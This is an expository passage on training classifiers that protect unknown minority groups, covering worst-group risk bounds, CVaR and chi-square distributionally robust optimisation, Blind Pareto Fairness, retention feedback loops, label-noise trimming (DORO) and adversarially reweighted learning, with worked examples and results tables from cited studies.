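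Suppose that half the residents of a neighbourhood belong to a minority and that a model is wrong for 20% of all residents. The minority's error rate could be anywhere from 0, if every mistake falls on other residents, to 40%, if every mistake falls on the minority. More data would give more precise estimates of the minority's share and the overall error rate, but would not narrow this range.

Regulators have nevertheless relied on single estimates of this kind. As Kallus and colleagues recount, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used probabilities of race based on surname and address in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Later tests on mortgage data, which record race, found that using imputed race tends to overstate disparities.

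### What it costs not to know the groups

Although a blind method cannot find the real groups, there is a limit to how much the lack of this knowledge can cost. Write R* for the lowest worst-case loss that a blind method can achieve when the floor equals the share of the smallest real group. Martinez and colleagues (2021) prove that

(worst real group's risk under the blind model) − (lowest achievable worst-group risk for the real groups) ≤ R* − (lowest achievable average risk)

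The floor covers every real group, so no real group can have a risk above R* under the blind model. The worst group's risk is never below the average risk, so even a developer who knew the groups could not reduce it below the lowest achievable average. Subtracting that lowest average from R* gives the bound.

In the example, R* is 0.25 and the lowest average risk is 0.16, so the bound is 0.09. The blind method loses exactly this much when both groups have the same mix, so no tighter general bound can be based on these two quantities alone. When the groups are the zeros and the ones, the blind method loses nothing.

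The excess error from not knowing the groups reaches its maximum only if some model with the lowest average risk serves every real group equally well. In that case, no group needed special protection and ordinary training would have been enough. This is a reason to look for evidence of a badly served group before adopting a blind method.

A developer can also estimate both terms of the bound without group labels. In the earlier example, where the rarer of two labels has a 10% chance at every input, the lowest average log loss is 0.325. Not knowing the groups can raise the worst-group loss by at most 0.175 at a floor of 0.5, 0.311 at a floor of 0.3 and 0.368 at a floor of 0.2. Below a floor of 0.2, the bound stops rising because the blind model already gives both labels equal probability.

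### When the worst-case loss is close to a real group's loss

The blind objective is an upper bound on the risk of every real group above the floor, and minimising it works well if the bound is close to the worst real group's risk. Hashimoto and colleagues, who use a different uncertainty set from CVaR, expect their bound to be tight when everybody within a group has the same loss. The CVaR bound is also tight in that case. In the opening example, CVaR at a floor of 0.1 equalled the small group's loss.

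They illustrate this with two clusters of people, the smaller containing 10% of the total. The model outputs a single point, and each person's loss is their distance from it. ERM places the point almost exactly on the larger cluster. The fairest point is halfway between the clusters, and DRO lands close to it without using data on who belongs to which cluster.

The bound is loose when a group with a low average loss contains some people with very high losses. Suppose a large group makes up 80% of the population and a small group 20%, and the floor is 0.2. A quarter of the large group, which is also 20% of the population, is hard to serve. The developer can choose between two models:

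| | Hard quarter of the large group | Rest of the large group | Small group | Worst real group's risk | Blind objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under model A, the average loss is 0.2 for the large group and 0.5 for the small group. The blind method chooses model B, which lowers the large group's average loss to 0.15 but raises the small group's to 0.6, even though the small group was already worse off. More data would only make it more certain that the method chooses B.

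Under a size floor, the hard quarter counts as a group like any other, and whether it deserves protection in its own right is a separate question. But a developer who adopted the method to protect a particular kind of minority would be disappointed. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the groups it protects may differ from those that have suffered historical discrimination. They suggest smoothness assumptions might tighten the bound.

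### What remains when only features define the groups

Duchi and colleagues (2020) use such an assumption in their guarantee for marginal DRO, in which a person's group may depend only on the input features. Their theorem states that, with high probability,

worst-group risk of the trained model ≤ R*_p + a term of order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1))

R*_p = min over h in H and η ≥ 0 of { (1/α) × ( E[ (m(x) − η)+^p ] )^(1/p) + η }

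The left side is the highest risk among all groups defined only by features, with a share of at least α. On the right, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features and m(x) is the model's expected loss at the input x. The developer chooses p, which must be above 1 and at most 2.

The term in n is estimation error. It vanishes as the data grow, although the guaranteed rate is very slow when there are many features. With ten features and p = 2, the term shrinks like n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2,048 times as much data.

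R*_p does not depend on n and is generally higher than the lowest achievable worst-group risk. If p were 1, the expression in braces would be the CVaR formula applied to m(x), and minimising it would minimise the worst-group risk. For any larger p, the p-th root of the average p-th power of a non-negative quantity is at least as large as its average, so the expression is an upper bound on the worst-group risk. R*_p is the minimum of that bound.

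This can lead the method to choose the wrong model. Suppose the floor is 0.2 and only two models are available. The first has an expected loss of 0.9 for a tenth of the population, whom the features identify, and 0.1 for everybody else. Its worst-group risk is 0.5, as in the previous section, but its upper bound with p = 2 is 0.9. The second model has an expected loss of 0.6 for everybody, so its worst-group risk and upper bound are both 0.6. Even with unlimited data, the method with p = 2 chooses the second model, although the first has the lower worst-group risk.

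Lowering p narrows the gap between the bound and the worst-group risk, which no amount of data can close. At p = 1.1, the first model's bound falls to about 0.59, and the method chooses correctly. But lowering p also makes the estimation term shrink more slowly as data are added. With ten features and p = 1.1, that term shrinks like n^(−1/110), so halving it would take more than 10^33 times as much data. The permanent gap is small when the amount by which m(x) exceeds the threshold η varies little across the population.

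These rates are guarantees for unfavourable cases, and results can be much better. Duchi and colleagues show that the objective computed from the data falls below the true upper bound by at most an error of order n^(−1/4), however many features there are. In their simulations, performance generally got worse as p approached 1, which suggests that estimation error mattered more than the permanent gap at the sample sizes they tried. Checking a finished model is also easier than training one. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) prove in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that they can estimate a fixed model's worst-group risk with an error of order 1/√n, even if their estimate of m(x) improves only at the slower rate of n^(−1/3).

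The theorem assumes that losses, features and outcomes are bounded. It also assumes that the loss and m(x) are smooth, meaning that they change by at most a constant L times the distance between two points. With only one outcome per input, the method has to learn about m(x) from the outcomes of similar inputs, which works only if similar inputs have similar expected losses. The 0-1 loss violates the smoothness assumption because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between predicted labels.

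The full theorem includes a further term, ε^(q−1)/α, where q = p/(p − 1) and ε controls how smooth the weights on examples must be. The developer can shrink this term by lowering ε, but this increases the constant multiplying the estimation error. The term and the estimation error therefore both disappear only if ε falls to zero slowly enough as the data grow.

Even a perfect version of this method would minimise the risk of the worst group that the features could define. If the real groups are less extreme, the extra error from not knowing them remains, however much data we have.

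### Why 0-1 loss leads back to ERM

Classifiers are usually judged by whether their answers are right, which is what 0-1 loss measures. As the previous section explained, the worst group under this loss is a collection of the model's mistakes, and its error rate is min(1, error/α), where "error" is the overall error rate. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, among models that always give the same answer to the same input, the minimisers are exactly the models that ERM with 0-1 loss would choose, as long as the lowest error rate is below α. If every model's error rate is at least α, they all have a worst-case loss of 1, so minimising it does not favour any of them.

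Suppose the floor is 0.2 and a real minority makes up 20% of the population. One classifier is wrong for 10% of people, all in the minority, so its error on the minority is 50%. Another is wrong for 12% of people in each group. The blind objective is 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so minimising it selects the first, even though the second has a much lower error on the minority.

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general version for uncertainty sets of the kind that Duchi and Namkoong study. As long as the worst-case error is below 1, one model has a lower worst-case error than another if and only if its ordinary error is also lower. Under 0-1 loss all mistakes are equally bad, so the worst distribution gives extra weight to all of them, and the worst-case error depends only on how many there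 are.

### Whether surrogate losses and restricted models help

In practice, developers train on a surrogate such as log loss instead of 0-1 loss, and their models cannot represent every possible function. With a surrogate, DRO and ERM often produce different models, but it is unclear whether the difference lowers a real group's error rate.

If the model can represent any function, lowering worst-group surrogate loss need not lower worst-group error. Hu and colleagues prove that, for common surrogates including log loss, DRO then has a solution that predicts the most likely label at every input, just as ERM does. In the earlier example with a 10% rarer label, lowering the floor on group size while it stays above the critical size reduces the worst group's surrogate loss by changing the predicted probabilities, but the predicted labels stay the same.

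For restricted models, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result about binary classification. ERM with some steeper loss could converge to any solution that DRO training with a surrogate loss converges to. A steeper loss penalises badly wrong predictions more heavily, as the exponential loss does compared with log loss. Under mild conditions, the steeper loss is still a sound surrogate for the ordinary error rate, so they argue that DRO still optimises for the best classifier on the training distribution but is more sensitive to outliers.

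This does not prove that the two methods choose the same classifier. If a straight boundary cannot fit everybody, a steeper loss can move it towards a minority whose members are far on the wrong side. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two clusters of users, one of which ERM gradually lost. In that simulation, a linear classifier trained by DRO with logistic loss, a form of log loss, kept its accuracy at about 80%. The losses were concentrated in the cluster that needed help.

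The evidence from ordinary datasets is less favourable to blind DRO. Hu and colleagues trained linear models with log loss on eight datasets, and blind DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight. They also measured error under the worst shift in the mix of labels within a fixed limit, and there blind DRO was better than ERM on two datasets, equal on one and worse on five. Restricted models and surrogate losses thus break the exact equivalence, but whether a real group benefits depends on whether its members have high surrogate losses.

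Very large networks restore the equivalence for a different reason. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that methods that change the weights of training examples, including DRO, produce almost the same model as ERM when a linear model or wide neural network has far more parameters than examples. *Contextures* (2025) explains the linear case. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters, and when there are more parameters than examples, typically only one such combination fits every example exactly. Training therefore reaches the same solution whatever the weights, provided that it continues until the loss reaches zero. This happens because there is too little data for the size of the model, so it would disappear with unlimited data, unlike the equivalence for 0-1 loss. Regularisation can also prevent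 it, as the experiments with group DRO showed.

Zhai and colleagues avoid the 0-1 result by choosing at random among several models. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong for 10% of people, and no person gets a wrong answer from more than one of them. With a subgroup-size floor of 10%, each classifier alone has a worst-case error of 1. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction gives nobody more than a 20% chance of error, so the worst-case error falls to 0.2, while the average error stays at 10%. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes, and random choice does not help a minority that all five get wrong. It also means that two identical applicants may receive different decisions.

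### What extra information would narrow the gaps

Better proxies help most directly when the groups are known but the labels are missing. In the neighbourhood where the model is wrong for 20% of residents, the minority's error rate could be anywhere between 0 and 40% if the minority made up 50% of residents. If it made up 95%, its error rate would be between about 16% and 21%. Kallus and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Location and income left a wide range of possible racial disparities in mortgage lending, while genetic data narrowed the range considerably in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

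A developer can also assume that group membership and outcomes are unrelated among people with the same proxies, which makes the disparities identifiable. Kallus and colleagues warn that this assumption is often false, since surname and address rarely capture everything that links race to a loan decision. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) examines when probabilities of membership suffice to identify a group's effect on an outcome. This effect holds other characteristics fixed, so it differs from the gap between group averages, and a developer concerned with subgroup risk would need the averages.

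When nobody knows the groups, it helps to know a limit on how much they can differ. In the 80/20 example, suppose the developer knows that no group contains more than 30% ones. The best θ against the worst permitted group is then 0.3. If both groups have the same mix, the risk is 0.17 instead of 0.25, and the extra risk from not knowing the groups falls from 0.09 to 0.01. Without such a limit, the developer can try to infer membership from features. According to *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), this is the best one can expect when one knows only that membership affects the features. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) bounds the resulting loss in performance, relative to models trained with the true groups, by how much the distributions of the inferred groups differ from those of the true groups. Confirming that this difference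 is small would again require some group labels.

Knowing which attributes can define a group helps tighten the worst-case bound. Li and colleagues let the developer choose any set of attributes, from a single variable up to all the features and the outcome. A shorter list gives a lower and more realistic bound but can miss combinations of attributes. In their warfarin data, prediction errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. Where feasible, collecting several labels for each input removes the permanent gap in R*_p, because the developer no longer needs a p above 1.

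With 0-1 loss, even rough knowledge of the groups breaks the equivalence with ERM, because reweighting whole groups cannot single out the mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested this by merging the classes of four datasets into broader ones and treating the original classes as groups. The table shows the error after the least favourable permitted change in the groups' shares:

| Dataset | ERM | DRO without groups | DRO with groups |
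|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Satimage (satellite images) | 62.1% | 66.2% | 50.5% |
| Letter (printed letters) | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 22.6% | 23.2% | 19.9% |

DRO with groups gave the best protection on all four datasets and DRO without groups the worst. However, DRO with groups had a higher average error than ERM, by about four percentage points on three of the datasets and by much more on Letter, where the error rose from 17.5% to 34.2%. The groups were the ones that the test would reweight, which a developer seldom knows in advance. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples by the time and place of collection, because they expect data gathered under the same conditions to become more or less common together.

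## Training with more weight on the hardest examples

A developer who knows nothing about the groups can still train on a worst-case objective by giving more weight to the examples on which the model currently has the highest loss. Hashimoto and colleagues published a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that measures distance between distributions with the chi-square divergence. Much later work builds on this method or uses it for comparison.

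### Chi-square DRO step by step

For any group, the density ratio L is how many times more common an example is in the group than in the whole population. If women make up half the population and three quarters of a group, L is 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men. The chi-square divergence is the population average of (L − 1)², which is 0.25 in this example. It is zero when the group has the same distribution as the population. The uncertainty set is a "ball" of every distribution with a divergence of at most r, the radius.

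The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the size floor α, the smallest share that a group in need of protection might have.
2. Set the radius to r = (1/α − 1)², so that the ball contains every group of at least that size.
3. Fix a threshold η and train the model to minimise the average of (ℓ − η)+², the squared amount by which each loss exceeds η.
4. For the trained model, calculate F = C × √E[(ℓ − η)+²] + η, where the constant C depends only on r.
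5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other values of η, and keep the model with the lowest F.

F is an upper limit on the average loss of every group in the ball. The argument resembles the one for CVaR. For any such group and any η,

E[Lℓ] = η + E[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E[L(ℓ − η)+] ≤ η + √E[L²] × √E[(ℓ − η)+²]

The left side is the group's average loss. The first inequality leaves out people whose loss is below η, and the second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because L averages 1, E[L²] equals 1 plus the divergence and is at most 1 + r. So C = √(1 + r) is large enough for every group in the ball. Each η gives an upper bound, and the lowest of these bounds equals the worst average loss in the ball.

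Step 3 is ordinary training with a different loss, so it works with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model on a few examples at a time. If the original loss is convex, the lowest F achievable at each η is convex in η, so a binary search finds the best threshold. For neural networks, developers try several values of η.

### What the threshold does to easy and hard examples

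During training, each example's weight is proportional to (ℓ − η)+. Examples with a loss below η get no weight. Above η, the weight grows with the loss, whereas CVaR gives every example above its threshold the same weight.

In the opening example, the model has a loss of 0.1 for nine people in ten and 0.9 for the remaining one. If η is 0.06, the excess losses are 0.04 and 0.84, so each badly served person counts 21 times as much as each of the others. If η is 0.1 or more, the other nine do not count. As the model improves for the badly served group, their excess loss shrinks and the weights become more equal.

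The threshold can be surprisingly high. In a simulation with logistic loss, Hashimoto and colleagues used η = 0.95, the optimal value for a floor of 0.2. A model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of only 0.69, so training ignored every example the classifier got right or narrowly wrong. The classifier learned only from people for whom it gave the true label a probability below about 39%.

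### How much slack the published numbers add

At a floor of 0.2, the paper's radius is (5 − 1)² = 16. The proof notes that L cannot exceed 1/α = 5 for a group of this size and then treats (L − 1)² as if it took its largest value, 16, for everybody. But L averages 1, so it can be as high as 5 for only a fifth of the population. Using the limit on L directly gives

E[(L − 1)²] = E[L²] − 1 ≤ (1/α) × E[L] − 1 = 1/α − 1

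which is 4. A ball of radius 4 already contains every group with a share of at least 20%.

The constant C is also larger than necessary. With the divergence as Hashimoto and colleagues define it, C should be √(1 + r), or √17 at their radius, but they give √(1 + 2r), or √33. The discrepancy probably arises because Duchi and Namkoong, whom they cite for the formula, put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, which halves the radius and makes √(1 + 2r) correct. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on protecting DRO from outliers, uses the same factor of ½ with half the radius, and its constant is √17 at this floor.

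The table shows what each choice means at a floor of 0.2. The last column gives the worst-case loss of the model in the opening example, which is 0.50 under CVaR.

| Choice | C | Smallest group share covered | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 4 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 20% | 0.66 |
| Radius 16 | √17 ≈ 4.12 | 5.9% | 0.90 |
| Radius 16 with the printed constant | √33 ≈ 5.74 | 3.0% | 0.90 |

Even the smallest sufficient ball gives a higher limit than CVaR, because it also contains distributions that no group above the floor could have. The distribution that produces the 0.66 makes the badly served tenth seven times as common as in the population, but in a group with a 20% share they can be at most five times as common. Zhai and colleagues prove in general that the CVaR limit is at least as tight. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred the chi-square ball because it is straightforward to optimise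 and did better than other divergences in their tests.

The slack leaves the guarantee valid for floors up to one half, but it makes the method more cautious than the developer asked for. A developer who enters a floor of 0.2 gets protection for groups of 6% or even 3%, and the model does worse for everybody else. Training also collapses into equal probabilities at a higher floor. In the earlier example where the rarer label has a 10% chance at every input, CVaR training collapses at a floor of 20%, while chi-square training with the paper's radius and the correct constant collapses at any floor below about 43%. A developer who tunes η directly avoids the problem, because C isn't used in step 3 and affects only which η the search selects.

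### Training on large datasets

The search over η can require many complete training runs. Levy, Carmon and colleagues note in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) that Hashimoto and colleagues give no upper bound on the computation their scheme needs. Earlier researchers found that the seemingly simpler method of adjusting the model and η together failed to converge for the chi-square ball.

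Levy and colleagues instead draw a small batch of examples, work out the worst-case weights within it, and use them to update the model. A small batch understates the worst-case loss on average, because the weight can only be spread over the few examples in it. The error shrinks as the batch grows, and in their experiments it was negligible with as few as ten examples. For convex losses, they prove that the number of gradient calculations needed does not depend on the size of the training set. They trained linear models on images of digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 9 to 36 times fewer gradient calculations than methods that process the whole dataset at every step.

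### How retraining can drive a badly served group away

Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method for services that retrain on data from their current users. Their name for the feedback loop described earlier, in which a poorly served group shrinks and then gets even worse service, is disparity amplification. In their retention model, group k changes in size from one round to the next as follows:

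users next round = users now × ν(R_k) + b_k

Here ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's risk R_k rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

The earlier example with groups at −1 and 1, squared-error loss and a retention rate of e^(−loss) shows how quickly ERM amplifies a small difference. At an output of 0, both groups have a loss of 1, so about 37% of users stay each round and newcomers replace the rest. If chance makes the group at 1 larger by 1% and the other smaller by 1%, ERM moves the output to 0.01. The larger group's loss falls to about 0.98, which raises its retention by about 2%. Because the group is also 1% larger, it keeps about 3% more users than before. Retained users make up about 37% of the group, so its surplus in the next round is about 1.1%. The surplus keeps growing by roughly a tenth each round while it is small.

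A model that minimises the worst group's loss would leave the output at 0, because moving towards either group raises the other's loss. Retention would stay equal, and the surplus would shrink from 1% to 0.37% in one round.

Whether a balance is stable under ERM depends on how far the model shifts when the mix of users changes and how strongly users react to errors. With absolute error instead of squared error, ERM fits only the larger group as soon as the sizes differ, and no retention function of this kind can keep the balance stable. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated three groups at the corners of a triangle, and found that one group dominated in every stable outcome under ERM, while the only stable outcome under DRO was equal numbers.

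DRO protects a group over time only if the group stays above the size floor. Hashimoto and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this. Suppose the floor is 20%, a group supplies 30% of newcomers, and no group keeps more than 80% of its users per round. Suppose also that the group starts above the floor and that the total number of users is no higher than the level newcomers and 80% retention could sustain. The group then stays above the floor as long as it keeps at least 70% of its members each round. The condition is hard to check because a developer rarely knows the retention function or how many newcomers belong to each group.

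In the two-cluster simulation described earlier, each group's features follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. One boundary classifies both groups well, but the best straight boundary for either group alone is only 50% accurate on the other. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 more per round, and users leave in proportion to the error rate. Under ERM, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most of the ten runs. DRO prevented this fall, and in a separate test it kept a group's accuracy at 75% even when the group made up only 1% of the data. The simulation favours DRO because a boundary that works well for both groups exists, and DRO only has to keep the classifier close to it.

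### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They used 366,361 tweets that an earlier project had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They built five training sets in which African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. They trained two autocomplete systems on each set, one with ERM and one with DRO. All ten were bigram models, which predict the next word from the current one.

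The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects on an on-screen keyboard that offered suggestions from one of the systems. There were 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect, and the researchers collected feedback from 1,000 assigned users. These users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing.

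For the minority dialect, African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 under ERM to 4.0, and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. It slightly lowered both measures for the majority dialect.

The study measured only the workers' ratings and their yes-or-no answers at the five dialect mixes. Running a real service for many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers fitted curves to these responses to estimate satisfaction and retention at every other mix, then used the curves in the retention model. Nobody actually left a service, and no system was retrained on the users who stayed. The reported medians therefore depend on both the measured responses and an assumed model of how users behave.

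The measurements also have weaknesses. The researchers assigned the dialects, so a worker who typed African-American English did not necessarily speak it. They measured satisfaction by asking workers how happy they were with the task as a whole, and used a question about the suggestions only as a quality check. Minority satisfaction and retention under DRO were also higher than the researchers expected. Workers' comments suggest that they valued correct completions of slang more than completions of common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect. The study is therefore decent evidence that DRO changes the experience of minority-dialect users, but weak evidence about how many would keep using a real product.

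### Blind Pareto Fairness

Chi-square DRO gives no weight to examples with losses below η, so it can leave those losses higher than necessary. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.5 on the worst-served fifth of the population, but the first has a loss of 0.1 on everyone else and the second has a loss of 0.3. If η is 0.3 or more, the training objective is the same for both models, even though the first is better.

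Blind Pareto Fairness, the method that Martinez and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects this. It turns the earlier contest between a model and an imagined adversary into a training algorithm. The adversary gives each training example i a weight w_i, which expresses how far the example belongs to the group. The weights must average α, the size floor, and each must lie between a small minimum ε and 1. The model tries to minimise the weighted loss, and the adversary tries to maximise it:

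(1/(nα)) × the sum over i of w_i × ℓ_i

The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Give every example the weight α and train the model, which amounts to ERM.
2. Raise each weight in proportion to the example's current loss.
3. Replace the weights with the nearest set that respects the limits and averages α.
4. Train the model on the new weights, in practice for one pass through the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds, and keep the last model.

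Without the minimum weight, the adversary would do best to put all the weight on the share α of examples with the highest losses, as in CVaR. With the experiments' floor of 0.2 and ε = 0.01, about 19% of examples can have a weight of 1 and the other 81% a weight of 0.01. In the example above, the better-served four fifths then have 4% of the total weight. The weighted loss is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.484 for the first model and 0.492 for the second, so training favours the first.

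Because of the minimum weight, the method can increase the worst group's loss to reduce everyone else's. At these settings, a reduction of more than about 0.24 for everyone else outweighs an increase of 0.01 for the worst group. With a higher ε, a smaller reduction is enough, and at ε = α all the weights are equal and the method becomes ERM. A developer can use ε to set how much the rest of the population counts.

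Martinez and colleagues prove that the weighted loss approaches the best achievable worst-group loss, up to the accuracy of the training step, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from all rounds, but in practice they use only the last one. Their proof that the minimum weight removes needless harm requires a convex class of models, which the neural networks in their experiments do not form.

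### Results against DRO and ERM

Martinez and colleagues trained Blind Pareto Fairness at 18 size floors from 0.05 to 0.9, and compared it with ERM and with chi-square DRO at 18 thresholds. Every classifier had one hidden layer of 512 units. The comparison covered four datasets. UCI Adult has about 48,000 records. Law School has grades, admission-test scores and family income for predicting who will pass the bar exam. COMPAS has the records of convicted criminals for predicting reoffending, and MIMIC-III has clinical notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care for predicting death.

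When the worst-served share of the test data was small, ERM had very high log losses on it, while the two blind methods, Blind Pareto Fairness and DRO, had much lower losses. ERM did best on the rest of the data. When the minimum group size was set low, both blind methods gave every label nearly equal probability, as expected from the result on critical group sizes. Blind Pareto Fairness generally matched DRO on the worst group and did better than DRO on the rest, by an amount that varied between datasets.

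The table compares the two methods' accuracy on some demographic groups, which neither method used in training. The Adult figures come from the final paper and the others from an earlier version by Martinez and colleagues. The classifier picks each label at random according to its predicted probabilities, so a model that gives both labels equal probability scores 50%.

| Dataset and group | Size floor | DRO | Blind Pareto Fairness |
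|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, white | 0.35 | 57.4% | 65.0% |
| Adult, Black | 0.35 | 59.4% | 69.7% |
| Adult, white | 0.45 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Adult, Black | 0.45 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Law School, non-white women | 0.15 | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| Law School, non-white women | 0.25 | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| COMPAS, African-American | 0.25 | 52.1% | 53.0% |
| MIMIC-III, Black | 0.25 | 62.6% | 60.6% |

The large gains on Adult at a floor of 0.35 disappear at 0.45. On MIMIC-III, DRO did slightly better for this group, but Blind Pareto Fairness did better on the worst-served quarter, at 58.9% against 55.9%. On COMPAS, both methods stayed near 50% at every floor in the table, which may be because the labels are very noisy. The Adult figures also need some caution, because the earlier version gives the same accuracies for floors of 0.25 and 0.4. The minimum weight is a sensible safeguard with little downside, but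 these results do not show a consistent benefit for demographic groups.

Giving more weight to the hardest examples does not reliably beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the worst labelled group. Zhai and colleagues tested this on three datasets, with four overlapping groups in COMPAS and sixteen each in CelebA and CivilComments. They chose the final model for every method using group labels in a validation set, which a developer without those labels could not do.

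| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | CVaR, average / worst group | Chi-square DRO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 68.5% / 68.2% | 67.9% / 67.3% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 83.9% / 67.8% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 89.1% / 63.9% | 90.1% / 65.6% |

On CelebA, chi-square DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 14 points but lowered average accuracy by 11. On CivilComments, its one-point gain was within the margin of error, and on COMPAS it was worse than ERM on both measures. Zhai and colleagues attribute much of this poor performance to outliers, including mislabelled examples, which also have high losses. More recent results are just as mixed. Gourabathina and colleagues found that CVaR training without any group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 75.5% on Waterbirds but cut it from 72.1% to 38.3% on MIMIC-IV.

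### Where the method is unsuitable

Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for loans, criminality or admissions, because it may protect the wrong people. They add that fairness is a causal question, and that a method using only observed losses can control only limited aspects of it. For example, a lender's hardest cases might be mostly high earners with irregular incomes. Training would then improve predictions for them, while a racial minority with a lower average loss could still face the same unjust refusals.

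The warning also applies to Blind Pareto Fairness, since it too selects people by their losses. COMPAS and Law School are close to the uses that Hashimoto and colleagues had in mind. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge the controversy over COMPAS and use it only as a benchmark, so their COMPAS results do not support using the method in court.

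## Keeping the weights from following noise instead of groups

Training on the hardest examples uses high loss to find the people a model serves badly, but it can put the weight on mislabelled examples instead. These also have a high loss, often higher than that of anyone in a neglected group, because the model is confident of the true label.

### How label errors take over the weights

Suppose a task has two labels and a minority group makes up 10% of the training examples. The model does well on the majority, but 5% of all training examples are from the majority and mislabelled.

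| Examples | Share of the data | Probability the model gives the recorded label | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 85% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Majority, wrong label | 5% | 5% | 3.00 |
| Minority | 10% | 40% | 0.92 |

With a size floor of 10%, CVaR is the average loss over the tenth of examples with the highest loss. Here these are all the mislabelled examples and half of the minority, and their average loss is 1.96. Raising the probability the model gives the minority's correct labels from 40% to 60% would correct its predictions for the minority but lower the objective only to 1.75. Cutting its confidence on the majority from 95% to 80% would lower the objective to 1.26 without improving predictions for any group. Chi-square DRO is even more vulnerable to label noise because its weights grow with the loss. With a threshold of 0.5, the mislabelled examples get three quarters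 of the total weight.

Zhai and colleagues saw the effect when training on COMPAS, where both CVaR and chi-square DRO did worse than ERM. Average and worst-group accuracy fluctuated during training, even though the DRO losses fell steadily on both training and test data. Optimisation was therefore working, but a lower DRO loss did not mean better predictions for any of the groups.

To find out whether outliers were the cause, they trained a model by ERM and removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss. They did this five times, removing 1,000 of the 5,049 examples in total, and both forms of DRO became accurate and stable on the rest. This is weak evidence by itself, since the fifth of a dataset with the highest loss probably includes many correctly labelled people for whom the model predicted poorly. More convincingly, they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which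 barely affected ERM but made both forms of DRO unstable again and much less accurate.

### Trimming the highest losses

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, DORO, discards the most extreme examples before looking for the worst group. For each batch of training examples, the algorithm

1. calculates the losses and sorts them;
2. drops a share ε of the examples, those with the highest losses;
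3. calculates the DRO objective on the rest and adjusts the model to reduce it.

The method assumes that a share of the training data comes from an arbitrary "outlier" distribution, that the rest is clean, and that the developer sets ε no lower than the true share of outliers. In the example above, ε = 5% removes exactly the mislabelled examples, and the worst-served tenth of the remaining examples are all minority members. With ε = 15%, the filter also removes the whole minority. A developer who does not know the error rate has to weigh the risk of keeping mislabelled examples against the risk of removing the minority.

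Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved accuracy and stability on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that the algorithm has no formal convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data. It also argues that DORO's theory rests on unusual assumptions about the losses, which can give worse error rates than standard robust statistics. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother form of DRO and analyses its convergence, assuming that filtering removes the outliers' influence as the data grow. Trimming is a reasonable heuristic when errors are rare and extreme, but it relies on the size of the loss, the same signal that caused noise to be confused with groups.

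### Letting a second network choose the weights

Another approach is to give extra weight only to regions of error that a simple rule can describe. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models in turn. The learner h predicts the label. The adversary f takes an input and its recorded label and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be high where the learner makes large errors. The objective is

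minimise over h, maximise over f: the sum over i of λ_i × ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

λ_i = 1 + n × f(x_i, y_i) / (the sum over j of f(x_j, y_j))

The objective divided by n is the average loss over all examples (from the 1 in λ_i) plus the average loss in the region the adversary has picked out. It therefore always penalises a high overall average. If the adversary outputs 1 for a tenth of the examples and 0 for the rest, each example in that tenth has a weight of 11 and every other example has a weight of 1, so the tenth has 55% of the total weight. The developer does not need to choose a minimum group size.

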